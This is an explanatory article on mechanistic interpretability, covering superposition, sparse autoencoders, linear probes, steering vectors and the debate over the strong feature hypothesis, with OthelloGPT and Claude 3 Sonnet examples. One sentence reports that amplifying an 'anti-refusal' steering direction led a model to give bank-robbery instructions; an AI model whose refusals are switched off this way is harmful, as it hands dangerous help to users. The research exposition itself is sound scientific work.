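# The Strong Feature Hypothesis: Are Neural Networks Made of Fixed, Human-Understandable Features?

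## What are features, directions and sparse autoencoders?

The strong feature hypothesis is the claim that a person could describe everything an artificial neural network computes with a sparse set of directions in the network's internal space, each representing one thing that people can understand. Lewis Smith described and criticised the hypothesis in August 2024, distinguishing it from the weaker claim that some features take this form. The dispute belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a trained network's outputs by examining its internal computations. Engineers choose the training procedure, which then sets the billions of numbers inside the network, but nobody writes down what those numbers mean.

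### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Most current language models are transformers, a design that passes every token through a stack of layers. The model first converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and each layer then computes new numbers from the ones it receives. An activation is the list of numbers the network holds at one layer while processing one token. This list is a vector, so it fixes a point in a space, just as two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper. A list of a thousand numbers fixes a point in a thousand-dimensional space, which researchers call activation space.

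The layers of a transformer pass information to one another through the residual stream, a running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on each token's vector separately. After layer n the stream is therefore

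h = embedding + (attention₁ + MLP₁) + … + (attentionₙ + MLPₙ)

Whatever one layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer adds something that cancels it. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. In GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, it has 1,600.

### Reading a feature off a direction

A feature is something a network represents, either a property of the input, such as "this text is in French", or an internal variable that the network uses. A more precise definition has been hard to find. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, which includes arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". The second counts only properties that people understand, which excludes any unfamiliar chemical structure that a protein-folding model may have discovered.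 The third, which they had in mind as they wrote, counts properties to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. They conceded that this definition was slightly circular.

A direction is an arrow in activation space, usually of length one. One can call a single direction an "atom" to avoid assuming anything about its meaning. The dot product measures how far an activation extends along a direction. To compute it, one multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. For the activation (3, 1) and the direction (0.6, 0.8), it is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. Two perpendicular directions have a dot product of zero.

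Now suppose that a network gives each feature its own direction w and records the feature's current value f by adding f copies of that direction to the activation:

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

If the directions are all perpendicular and of length one, the dot product of h with w₁ equals f₁, because every other term contributes zero. Researchers call this a linear representation. Only the step from feature values to activation has to be linear. Computing a feature's value, such as whether a sentence is sarcastic, may take many layers of nonlinear computation. A neuron in the next layer can then pick out a feature in a single step, because it begins by taking a weighted sum of its inputs, which is a dot product.

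### Why single neurons were hard to interpret

The most convenient directions would be individual neurons. A neuron is one entry in the inner layer of an MLP, where the network applies a nonlinear function to each entry separately. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Because the function acts on each entry separately, features have some reason to line up with neurons. The residual stream has no such preferred axes, because one could rotate the whole space and adjust the surrounding weights to match without changing the model's behavior.

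Some neurons correspond to a single feature. For example, vision models contain neurons that respond to curves at a particular angle. Such neurons seem to be rare in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are called polysemantic, and when one is active, we learn little about what the network is representing.

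### Superposition

Elhage, Hume and colleagues offered an explanation for polysemantic neurons. A space of n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit into it grows exponentially with n. A network could therefore store far more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap a little. This is called superposition, and it would make polysemantic neurons unavoidable because there would be more features than neurons.

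Elhage and colleagues showed that the effect can occur by training tiny networks to compress five made-up features into two numbers and then reconstruct all five, with a ReLU at the end. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, the network kept four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it kept all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

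*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through a simple case with three features in two dimensions. The features' directions are arrows of length one, set 120 degrees apart: A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). The dot product of any two of them is −0.5. If only A is active, at strength 1, the activation is (1, 0). The reading for each feature is the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction, which gives 1 for A, as it should, and −0.5 for B and C, which should be zero. These unwanted readings are called interference. A ReLU sets them to zero here because they are negative, and the same holds when any single feature is active, at any strength.

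With more than one feature active, the trick fails:

| Features switched on | Readings for A, B, C | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| A at 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A at 1, B at 1 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A at 1, B at 0.4 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| A, B and C at 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When A and B are both fully on, each reduces the other's reading to half its true value. When B is weaker, it disappears from the readings. A better procedure could still recover the true values in these two cases if we knew that at most two features were ever on, because each pair of directions covers its own third of the plane. No procedure can recover the values in the last row, because the three arrows cancel and the activation is identical to the one when no feature is on.

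How much this matters depends on how often features are active together. Suppose each of the three features is active independently with probability p. If p is one half, 57 per cent of the inputs with any active feature have two or more. If p is one in a hundred, only 1 per cent do. Features that are rarely active are called sparse, and sparsity makes superposition practical.

Shi and colleagues calculate this tradeoff in an even smaller case, where two on-or-off features, each on with probability p, share one number. The first is stored as +1 and the second as −1. The readout errs only when both are on, which gives a total expected squared error of 2p². Storing one feature perfectly and ignoring the other gives an error of p, so sharing is more accurate whenever p is below one half.

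Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Polysemantic neurons can have other causes. For example, if two features lie on perpendicular directions at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons, both neurons will respond to both features, even though the directions don't overlap.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

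If a network uses superposition, it has more feature directions than dimensions, and nobody has a list of them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small, separate network meant to find these directions. The method belongs to an older family of techniques called dictionary learning, which rebuild a signal as a sum of a few patterns from a large stock. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic applied it to language models, and in parallel so did *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024).

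The researchers first run the language model over a large body of text and store its activations at one chosen place. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion of them. The SAE then handles each activation x in two stages. The encoder has one unit for every entry in the dictionary, and each unit takes the dot product of x with a learned direction eᵢ, adds a learned constant bᵢ and applies a ReLU:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

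A negative constant acts as a threshold, so that weak interference counts as zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation by giving each unit a second learned direction dᵢ and adding these up in proportion to the units' values:

x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where c is a fixed offset. The units are the SAE's latents. Many papers call them features, but Shi and colleagues prefer the neutral word because whether a latent matches a feature of the network is the very thing to be established.

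Training adjusts all the learned numbers to make a single quantity, the loss, as small as possible. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used, the loss for one activation is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ (f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + f₃‖d₃‖ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activation and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds an amount proportional to the strength of each active latent, and λ sets its weight. Counting the active latents would be a more direct penalty, but a count does not change smoothly, so training could not use it to determine which way to adjust the SAE. The penalty includes the lengths ‖dᵢ‖ because otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty by shrinking every f and lengthening every d to compensate, without becoming any sparser.

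The three-arrow example shows what the penalty does. An SAE with latents along A, B and C can rebuild the activation (1, 0) perfectly with one latent at strength 1, for a penalty of λ. An SAE with latents along two perpendicular directions, 45 degrees to either side of A, can also rebuild it perfectly, but it needs both latents at about 0.71, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Both have zero reconstruction error on this activation, so only the penalty favours the first SAE, which uses only one latent.

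A dictionary usually has many more latents than the activations have dimensions. Bricken and colleagues studied a layer of 512 neurons with dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents. Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model released in 2024, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on any one token. Some later designs drop the penalty and keep a fixed number of the strongest latents for each activation.

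### How a latent gets its label

SAE training uses no verbal descriptions and produces latents identified only by number. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) stresses that the names come afterwards, when a person or another model looks at the inputs that activate a latent most strongly and notes what they have in common. Templeton and colleagues labelled one latent "Golden Gate Bridge" because nearly all the texts that activated it most strongly mentioned the bridge. It also activated more weakly on similar bridges and other tourist attractions.

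Nobody can do this by hand for millions of latents. In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* automated the process, using GPT-4 to write and score an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues adapted the procedure to SAEs in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024). They ran the model and its SAE over 10 million tokens and recorded where each latent was active. For each latent, they gave a language model 40 snippets of 32 tokens, with the activating tokens marked, and asked for a short description. A scoring model then received the description and new sentences, and predicted which sentences would activate the latent. One latent's description was about American football positions, specifically the tight end. A scorer using that description should pick a sentence about the tight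 end Rob Gronkowski and not one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*.

The label depends on which snippets the explaining model sees. Paulo and colleagues found that the strongest examples alone tend to produce clear but narrow descriptions that miss the weaker cases, while a wider sample produces broader ones. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) therefore mixes the five strongest contexts with five random ones. It also gives the explaining model a list of the output tokens that the latent makes more or less likely, since some latents are easier to describe by what they lead the model to write and get labels of the form "Say X".

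### Probes and steering

An SAE looks for directions in unlabelled activations, whereas researchers train a probe to detect a property they have already chosen. They collect activations from texts labelled as having or lacking the property, such as being in French, and train a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the linear form, which learns one direction and predicts that a text has the property if the dot product of its activation with that direction is above a threshold.

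Steering changes activations instead of reading them. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), researchers run the model on two contrasting prompts, subtract one activation from the other, multiply the difference by a chosen strength and add the result at one layer while the model processes new text. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) averages the difference over hundreds of pairs, which reduces noise from the wording of any one pair. The direction can also come from an SAE latent. When Templeton and colleagues held the Golden Gate Bridge latent at ten times its highest normal value, Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge.

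## What exactly does the strong feature hypothesis claim?

Smith was working on sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind when he published *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), an essay that gives his own views and not his team's. It starts from a statement common in interpretability papers, that neural networks represent features as directions in activation space. Researchers call this the linear representation hypothesis (LRH). Smith pointed out that it has two readings:

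- Under the weak LRH, some or many of the features that a network uses are directions.
- Under the strong LRH, all of them are, or at least the vast majority.

Smith considers the weak form well supported and the strong form speculative. Finding many linear features does not tell us how many features take some other form, and the usual tools are poorly suited to finding out. SAEs can find only directions, whatever format the network uses.

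### Atoms, features and single meanings

Smith calls a direction an "atom" and the thing it stands for a "feature", because the literature uses "feature" for both and for other things. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four current uses of the word: individual neurons, directions, entries in an SAE's dictionary and nodes in a diagram of the network's computation. When the same word covers a direction and what it stands for, a researcher who reports an "Arabic feature" has already assumed that the direction stands for Arabic.

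The monosemanticity assumption, as Smith calls it, adds that every atom stands for one thing that people can understand without knowing the rest of the network. Smith admits that this is hard to state precisely, because it is unclear what a single meaning is. "Dog" could be treated as a simple concept or as a compound of all the breeds. A network might give greyhounds their own direction or represent them as a variation on "dog", and the idea of a simple concept doesn't settle which is right. The comparative version is safer, since a particular atom can clearly be more monosemantic than a particular neuron.

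The strong feature hypothesis is the strong LRH and the monosemanticity assumption taken together. The two are logically independent, as Smith stressed in reply to a commenter. One concerns the format in which a network stores something, and the other concerns whether people can understand what it stores. All four combinations are possible:

| | People can understand it in isolation | People cannot understand it in isolation |
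|---|---|---|
| **A single direction represents it** | The Golden Gate Bridge, in Claude 3 Sonnet | A counter in an internal loop (hypothetical) |
| **No single direction represents it** | The day of the week, on a circle | The same counter, on a circle (hypothetical) |

Smith's example is a loop counter, which tracks how many times a program has repeated a step. If a network did something similar within a single pass through its layers, it might well give the count its own direction. But the count would match nothing in the input or output, so someone reading the texts that most strongly activated that direction would find no common theme. They could understand it only by working out the procedure it belongs to. The example only requires that such a counter be possible, even if nobody has seen one. Smith would find it somewhat surprising if inputs and outputs could explain every feature,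 since that would suggest that transformers can do only shallow computations.

The weekday case is the reverse. People understand what Tuesday is, but *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports that some language models represent the seven days as points around a circle, which takes two dimensions. A loop counter stored on a circle would be the fourth case, in which both halves of the hypothesis fail.

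Once someone has worked out the procedure, the counter is a familiar kind of object, but the unfamiliar chemical structure that Elhage and colleagues imagined in a protein-folding model might still be obscure. Although both would violate the monosemanticity assumption, the violation would be much harder to fix for the chemical structure.

### What follows if both halves are true

If the strong LRH holds, every variable that the computation depends on is the strength of some atom in the activations. If the monosemanticity assumption holds too, each atom has a label. One could then translate any activation into a list such as "French text: 0.9; question: 0.4; bridges: 0", and describe the next layer as a rule that turns one labelled list into another. Smith concludes that a large enough catalogue of atoms would describe the model completely. The catalogue would still need the rules that connect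 its entries, and Smith worries that researchers working on catalogues focus too little on what the features do.

The strong LRH and the monosemanticity assumption together imply that a complete dictionary of features would let people understand the model, but neither is enough alone. Without the monosemanticity assumption, the dictionary could still include every variable, but many entries would have no useful label. People might be able to understand everything the network represents even if the strong LRH were false, but a list of directions would miss some of it or break it into pieces. This is why the hypothesis matters for enumerative safety, the proposal to establish that a model is safe by listing all its features and checking them.

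### A definition that assumes the answer

The picture goes back to *Toy Models of Superposition*, which separates it into two properties. The first, decomposability, means that one can break activations down into features whose meaning does not depend on the values of other features. The second, linearity, means that the features correspond to directions. Elhage and colleagues expected both properties to be widespread, which is a weaker claim than saying that they are universal.

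They go further in their working definition of a feature as a property of the input to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron. Under this definition, a real network is a compressed version of an imagined larger one that has a neuron for every feature. Smith objects that this makes sense only if the world already divides into definite "properties of the input" and a large enough network would give each of them a single atom.

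The definition also protects the strong LRH from counterexamples. Suppose that even the largest networks represented the days of the week on a circle and never gave any day its own neuron. By this definition, the day of the week would not be a feature, so one could still say that all features are directions. Elhage and colleagues saw part of this problem when they noted that whether a representation is linear depends on what counts as a feature, and they warned against settling on a definition too early.

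Barez and colleagues define a feature as any geometric structure in activation space that predicts a concept and causally affects its expression. This definition doesn't assume linearity, since a feature can be a curve as well as a direction. But they introduce the term for representations of concepts that humans can interpret, which brings in part of the monosemanticity assumption. They define a concept more broadly, as a reusable unit of information that need not have a natural human description, and note that few researchers have studied concepts without one.

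### Two meanings of "linear"

The weekday result led Chris Olah, one of the authors of *Toy Models*, to reconsider the word "linear" in July 2024. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), he wrote that the earlier definition had run together two claims. One is that features are one-dimensional. The other is that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense, which requires two things:

- Adding the vectors for two features represents both features together.
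- Multiplying a feature's vector by a positive number changes how strongly the feature is present, but not what it is.

Olah considers mathematical linearity the more important claim. He thinks most interpretability work can adapt with little change if some features have several dimensions. But if representations are not mathematically linear, he wrote, "it's back to the drawing board", because researchers would have to rethink basics such as how to interpret a network's weights.

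A feature can pass one of these tests and fail the other. The weekday circle takes two dimensions, but it can still be mathematically linear because each day is an arrow from the centre in its own direction, and a longer arrow can mean the same day represented more strongly. A city's latitude may be one-dimensional without being mathematically linear. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) suggests that language models may store some coordinates as values along a direction. If latitude is stored this way, doubling 30 degrees gives 60 degrees, which is a different latitude, not a stronger representation of the same one. The paper also notes that researchers still disagree about how to formulate the LRH.

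The weekday circle therefore counts against the strong LRH as Smith states it, with one direction per feature, but not necessarily against Olah's revised version. Smith knew of the broader view and thought most of his arguments would still apply to it. That seems right for the objections about meaning, since a loop counter is just as hard to interpret from the input text whether it takes up one dimension or two.

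### Who holds the view?

Smith was not sure that anyone firmly held the strong feature hypothesis, and he expected many researchers to have more nuanced views. In a footnote he welcomed the charge that he was attacking a straw man, because he considered the view extremely naive. He objected mainly to how the hypothesis is used in practice. He thought interpretability researchers could rely on it without fully believing it, just as economists rely on theories that assume people are rational while knowing that they aren't always.

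Smith's best example is how researchers evaluate dictionaries. They often look at the texts that activate each latent and report what share of the latents someone can explain. Under this method, an SAE would score lower for correctly finding a loop counter. The LRH and superposition do not justify the lower score, because neither implies that people can understand every atom. The method also assumes monosemanticity, which Smith thinks papers rarely acknowledge.

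A second example is how researchers estimate the number of features still to be found. In the July 2024 update, Olah described an SAE that had found 13 million features, including some for neighbourhoods of San Francisco. But Claude also knew about small coffee shops and street intersections in the city. Olah estimated that each neighbourhood had at least a hundred such places, and inferred that at least a hundred times as many features were still missing. Smith objects that this kind of argument works only if a model needs an atom for everything it knows. He thinks some knowledge may be tacit, meaning it shows in the model's behaviour without being stored as a separate variable.

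Smith also believed that some people really did hold the strong view, and he cited an illustration from Olah's July notes that he could not read any other way. Olah was more guarded in the text, where he wrote that he was not at all confident that any of his definitions would last, and that imperfect theories can still be productive. He also suspected that most features might be too rare for anyone to detect, and compared them to dark matter. This suspicion is about whether researchers can find all the features, and it is compatible with the view that the network's knowledge consists of features that could in principle be listed.

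Recent reviews reject the strong LRH more openly. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reports that studies have shown it to be false for some models. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls a demanding version of it "almost certainly false" for transformer language models, but accepts that directions approximate some features well. Barez and colleagues treat the LRH as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

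Researchers' methods have changed less than their stated opinions. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 16 papers that used the term up to the end of 2023 and 447 new ones in 2025 alone. They found that much of the literature uses the hypothesis mainly to justify linear tools such as probes, SAEs and steering vectors. That alone does not show that these researchers accept the strong form, because a probe for French text requires only that French text be linearly represented, and Smith says that SAEs can be useful if the weak LRH and superposition hold. Treating the output of such tools as a complete account of the model does require the strong form.

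Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues later tested whether SAEs helped to detect harmful intent in user prompts that differed from the training examples. Linear probes did better, so the team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority. This is evidence against the usefulness of dictionaries, but not against the weak LRH, because a linear probe also relies on a direction.

### Can anyone test it?

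Lee and colleagues ask whether the LRH is a scientific hypothesis, which requires that it be open to refutation. They conclude that the strong form qualifies, because a single feature that is not a direction would refute the claim that all features are directions. They cite the weekday circle as one counterexample. Another comes from gated recurrent units, an older type of network that processes a sequence one step at a time. These networks can store a token's position in the length of a vector, so that different positions form concentric layers, like an onion. This also violates mathematical linearity, because lengthening the vector changes the position it represents.

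These refutations apply to the survey's wording, "all features". Smith's wording also allows for "the vast majority", which a handful of counterexamples cannot refute. Testing that claim would require counting a network's features and finding what share are directions. Nobody has a list of those features, and researchers disagree about what counts as a feature.

The weak form is harder still to refute. When a feature turns out not to be linear, a defender can reply that it was never one of the "some" features in question. Supporting evidence is also hard to generalize, because we can learn little about one feature from a result about another, even when the two share a name. For example, one study of "gender" looked at pairs of words such as "king" and "queen", while another looked at gender bias in sentences about nurses. New models also keep replacing the ones researchers have studied, and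 a result for an old model may not hold for its successor.

Lee and colleagues therefore propose that every claim about linear representation name four things: the model, the location inside it, the feature and the data. The claim should also say whether it concerns the formation of a representation or its use. A feature is linearly represented, in their sense, if some weights W and constants b satisfy

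average over the data of loss(W h(x) + b, y(x)) ≤ ε

Here h(x) is the activation at the chosen location for input x, y(x) is the feature's true value, and ε is the tolerated error. For a feature with a few possible values, the loss can be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the average loss is the error rate.

An experiment by Nanda and colleagues, described in the survey, shows why the choice of feature matters. They studied OthelloGPT, a small transformer trained on the moves of the board game Othello. Linear probes classified stones as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, with 99 per cent accuracy at the fourth layer. Probes that classified the stones as black or white were right only 62 to 75 per cent of the time, which on its own could have suggested that the model stores the board nonlinearly. If one tolerates an error of 5 per cent, the "mine"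 or "yours" feature passes the test and the black or white feature fails, although both describe the same stones.

The choice of data can matter just as much. Using sums such as "king" minus "man" plus "woman", the GloVe word vectors solved 75 per cent of the analogies on one test but fewer than 30 per cent on a larger set.

A passing score shows only that a linear readout can recover the feature. To show that the network uses the feature, researchers have to change the activation and check that the output changes to match. In the Othello case, they would edit the activation so that it represents one of "my" stones as "yours", then check whether the predicted moves fit the altered board.

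The formula makes individual claims testable, but it doesn't test whether each feature has one direction. If the seven days lie evenly around a circle of radius 1, the dot product with Tuesday's direction is 1 for Tuesday, about 0.62 for Monday and Wednesday, and lower for the other days. A probe with a threshold of 0.8 then identifies Tuesday perfectly. The day of the week therefore passes the survey's test for linear representation, even though the survey lists it as a counterexample to the strong LRH. A successful probe doesn't show whether the network has seven separate atoms or one circle. Olah similarly pointed out that a property chosen in advance for a probe still corresponds to a direction, even if it belongs to a larger shape.

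Testing features one at a time cannot confirm the strong feature hypothesis either, because it would never show that the list of features was complete. Failing to find a feature is also ambiguous. One commenter on Smith's essay observed that existing techniques could not distinguish a network that violates the strong LRH from one that obeys it with features people cannot understand. In both cases, researchers would search for the directions of familiar concepts and sometimes not find them. Smith agreed that the LRH was difficult to test in isolation and argued that researchers should look for a strong version that makes definite predictions.

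He suggested one such prediction in the same exchange. If a network really has a fixed set of true features, an SAE that is wide enough or well enough tuned should converge on them. The results might even change suddenly when varying the SAE's settings led it to the right set. This test is more useful than checking features one by one because it doesn't require a list of them in advance. Smith said that, as far as he knew, nobody had found evidence of such convergence, even in toy models, where researchers choose the features themselves.

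## How good is the evidence that networks use linear features?

The oldest evidence for linear features comes from word vectors, which represent each word as a fixed list of numbers. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues found that these vectors differ in regular ways. For example, "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman". If the same difference separates every such pair, it is a direction for gender, and adding it to the female word's vector should give the male word's vector.

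Analogy tests check this on many pairs. To complete "a is to b as c is to …", the tester computes b − a + c and picks the word whose vector is closest in direction to the result. The GloVe vectors were much less accurate on BATS, a larger set of analogies, which shows that success on one test may not carry over to another. Word vectors also ignore context, so "bad" has the same vector in "a bad film" and "not bad at all". They are only indirect evidence about a transformer's activations, which change with the surrounding text.

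Merullo and colleagues looked for linear relations in two transformers, GPT-J and OLMo 7B, by testing whether a formula Wh + b could turn a model's activation h for a subject into its activation for the related object. According to Lee and colleagues, this tended to work when the training text often mentioned the subject and object together, as with countries and capitals. It tended to fail for rarer pairings, such as companies and their chief executives. But earlier work found that models learned both relations well, so a model can learn a relation that no such formula captures.

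### The Othello board

The most thoroughly studied case is OthelloGPT. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move flips any opposing discs caught in a line between the new disc and another of the player's discs, so a disc can change colour many times.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained the eight-layer model on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received only the names of the squares played, not the rules or a picture of the board. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, against 93 per cent for an untrained copy. Memory of particular games cannot explain this, because the error rate rose only to 0.02 per cent when the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data.

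They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20 per cent of squares, not much better than the roughly 27 per cent for a network with random weights. Probes with a hidden layer, which can compute nonlinear functions, were wrong on only 1.7 per cent. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represented the board, but not in a simple linear form. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the worry that a nonlinear probe might itself compute the state of the board. A control in the original experiment partly answers this, because the same kind of probe was still wrong on about a quarter of squares when applied to the random network.

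Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, kept the model but labelled the discs "mine" or "yours". The accuracy of the linear probes jumped:

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy at the earliest point tested | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| With a hidden layer | Black, white, empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
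| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

The labels matter because the players alternate. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black when m × t = 1 and white when m × t = −1. Suppose the network stores m and t along separate directions. A linear probe for colour then computes a score am + bt + c, which must be positive for black and negative for white. The scores for the two black cases, (m, t) = (1, 1) and (−1, −1), add up to 2c, and so do the scores for the two white cases, (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No linear probe can classify all four cases correctly, because 2c would have to be both positive and negative. A probe with a hidden layer can compute m × t, which would explain why it did so well.

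A failed linear probe is a reason to doubt the chosen label before doubting that the network uses linear features. Nanda and colleagues warn researchers about "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model. They imagine a network that calculates gravity and has a neuron whose activation is the square of the distance between two objects. One could say the neuron represents distance nonlinearly or squared distance linearly, and the second description may be more natural because Newton's formula uses the square.

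A researcher who can keep relabelling a feature until a linear probe succeeds will never find a nonlinear one. In the Othello case, however, the new label also passed a test that it could have failed. Nanda and colleagues took 1,000 positions and changed the owner of one disc in each by adding the probe's "mine" or "yours" direction to the residual stream. They then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The change reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, about the same as the 0.12 achieved by Li and colleagues' method, which repeatedly adjusts the activations using the nonlinear probe. Erasing a disc by adding the "empty" direction reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02.

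This is strong evidence that the model uses a linear representation of the board, but that representation does not explain all its predictions. From about the middle of the game, the model often found the legal moves before the layer where the probes could read the full board correctly. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it also has simpler ways to find legal moves when few squares are left. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) cites later findings that the model's board representation is fragile, especially for different positions that allow the same next moves.

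A probe can also be accurate without reading anything the model relies on. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) describes a board-game model whose probe matched the true position better than the model's own moves did. Training the model and the probe together barely reduced the number of illegal moves, which suggests only a weak causal link between what the probe reads and how the model moves.

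### What the input already gives away

A high probe score can also come from clues in the input. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) compared the scores of published probes with a "floor", the score that a simple predictor reaches from a surface description of the input. For Othello, the predictor was given who had placed each disc but not any later flips. It classified 80 per cent of squares correctly as black, white or empty, while the linear probe classified 74 per cent correctly. The probe's score was therefore no evidence that the model tracked flips. When discs were labelled "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white, the floor was 81 per cent and the linear probe reached 99 per cent, so the floor does not explain that result.

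Marks and Tegmark reported in 2023 that language models represent the truth of a statement along a direction. Garg found that when the statements compared two numbers, patterns of letters and words alone predicted the truth with 97 to 99 per cent accuracy, so a probe's high accuracy on these statements is weak evidence that the model represents truth. But probes trained on these comparisons also classified statements about Spanish–English translations with 97 per cent accuracy, while the text patterns did no better than guessing. This is much better evidence for a general truth direction than any score on a single set of statements.

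Probes for the location of places around the world also beat a predictor given only the letters in each name, but probes for places within New York City did not. Probes for a user's age, gender, education and socio-economic status scored 94 to 98 per cent on conversations that a model had written to reveal those attributes. A text classifier scored 92 to 98 per cent on the same conversations. The probes may be reading a real representation of the user, but this test cannot show that they are, because the classifier did about as well from the text alone.

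### Steering with directions

Steering provides more direct evidence because researchers change the activations and observe the effect on the output. The most famous example is the Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet. Researchers have reported similar results for sentiment, truthfulness and refusal (a model's tendency to decline a request). *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* credits the refusal direction to Arditi and colleagues (2024).

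The largest demonstration so far, published in *Science* in February 2026, covers 512 concepts and uses a method the researchers first described in 2025. According to MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models*, the concepts fell into five classes: fears, kinds of expert, moods, favourite places and personas. They included a fear of marriage, a "conspiracy theorist" and a fan of Boston. When the team strengthened a concept they called "anti-refusal", a model gave instructions for robbing a bank.

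In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) collect prompts that do and don't express a concept, about 100 of each in MIT News's example. At every layer, they train a nonlinear classifier to tell the two groups apart. They then calculate which changes to the activations would most affect the classifier's answer, average over the training examples and keep the most influential direction, c. Although the classifier is nonlinear, they steer the model simply by adding a multiple of c to every token's activation at every layer.

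Beaglehole and colleagues also steered models towards combinations of concepts, such as dishonest answers in Shakespearean English, by adding the concepts' vectors. This is relevant to Olah's more important sense of linearity, in which the sum of two features' vectors represents both features together. Other teams had tried to combine steering vectors and failed, so the success may depend on how one extracts the vectors.

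### Why steering is unreliable

A steering vector that works on average can still fail on many prompts, either by doing nothing or by pushing the answer the wrong way. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a thesis by Joschka Braun, examines 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour, using Llama 2 7B Chat. Earlier work had shown that steering this model worked well for some of these behaviours and badly for others.

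Braun found two measurements that predict how reliable a steering vector will be. Steering was more reliable when the activation differences that make up the average pointed in similar directions. If two pairs of prompts give the differences (1, 2) and (1, −2), the average is (1, 0), which is about 63 degrees from both. Steering was also more reliable when the activations of positive and negative examples overlapped less along the steering direction.

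Braun concludes that steering fails when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents a behaviour. The measurements fit this explanation, but they could also reflect poor training prompts. If the two prompts in each pair differ in several irrelevant ways, the differences between their activations will scatter even when a single direction represents the behaviour well.

The thesis also compared seven styles of training prompt, which produced vectors that pointed in noticeably different directions but performed about equally well. This makes it harder to claim that a particular direction is the model's representation of honesty or politeness.

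Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, offer a mathematical explanation. For a small steering strength α, adding αv to an activation changes the output scores by approximately αJv, where the matrix J describes how sensitive the scores are to each part of the activation. If some other vector u has no effect on the output, so that Ju = 0, then

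J(v + u) = Jv

and v + u steers exactly as well as v. Suppose, for example, that the output depends only on the first of two numbers. Then (1, 0) and (1, 5) have the same effect, although they are 79 degrees apart. Whenever such a u exists, infinitely many vectors steer equally well, and no test of the output can pick out the true one. The proof covers only this linear approximation.

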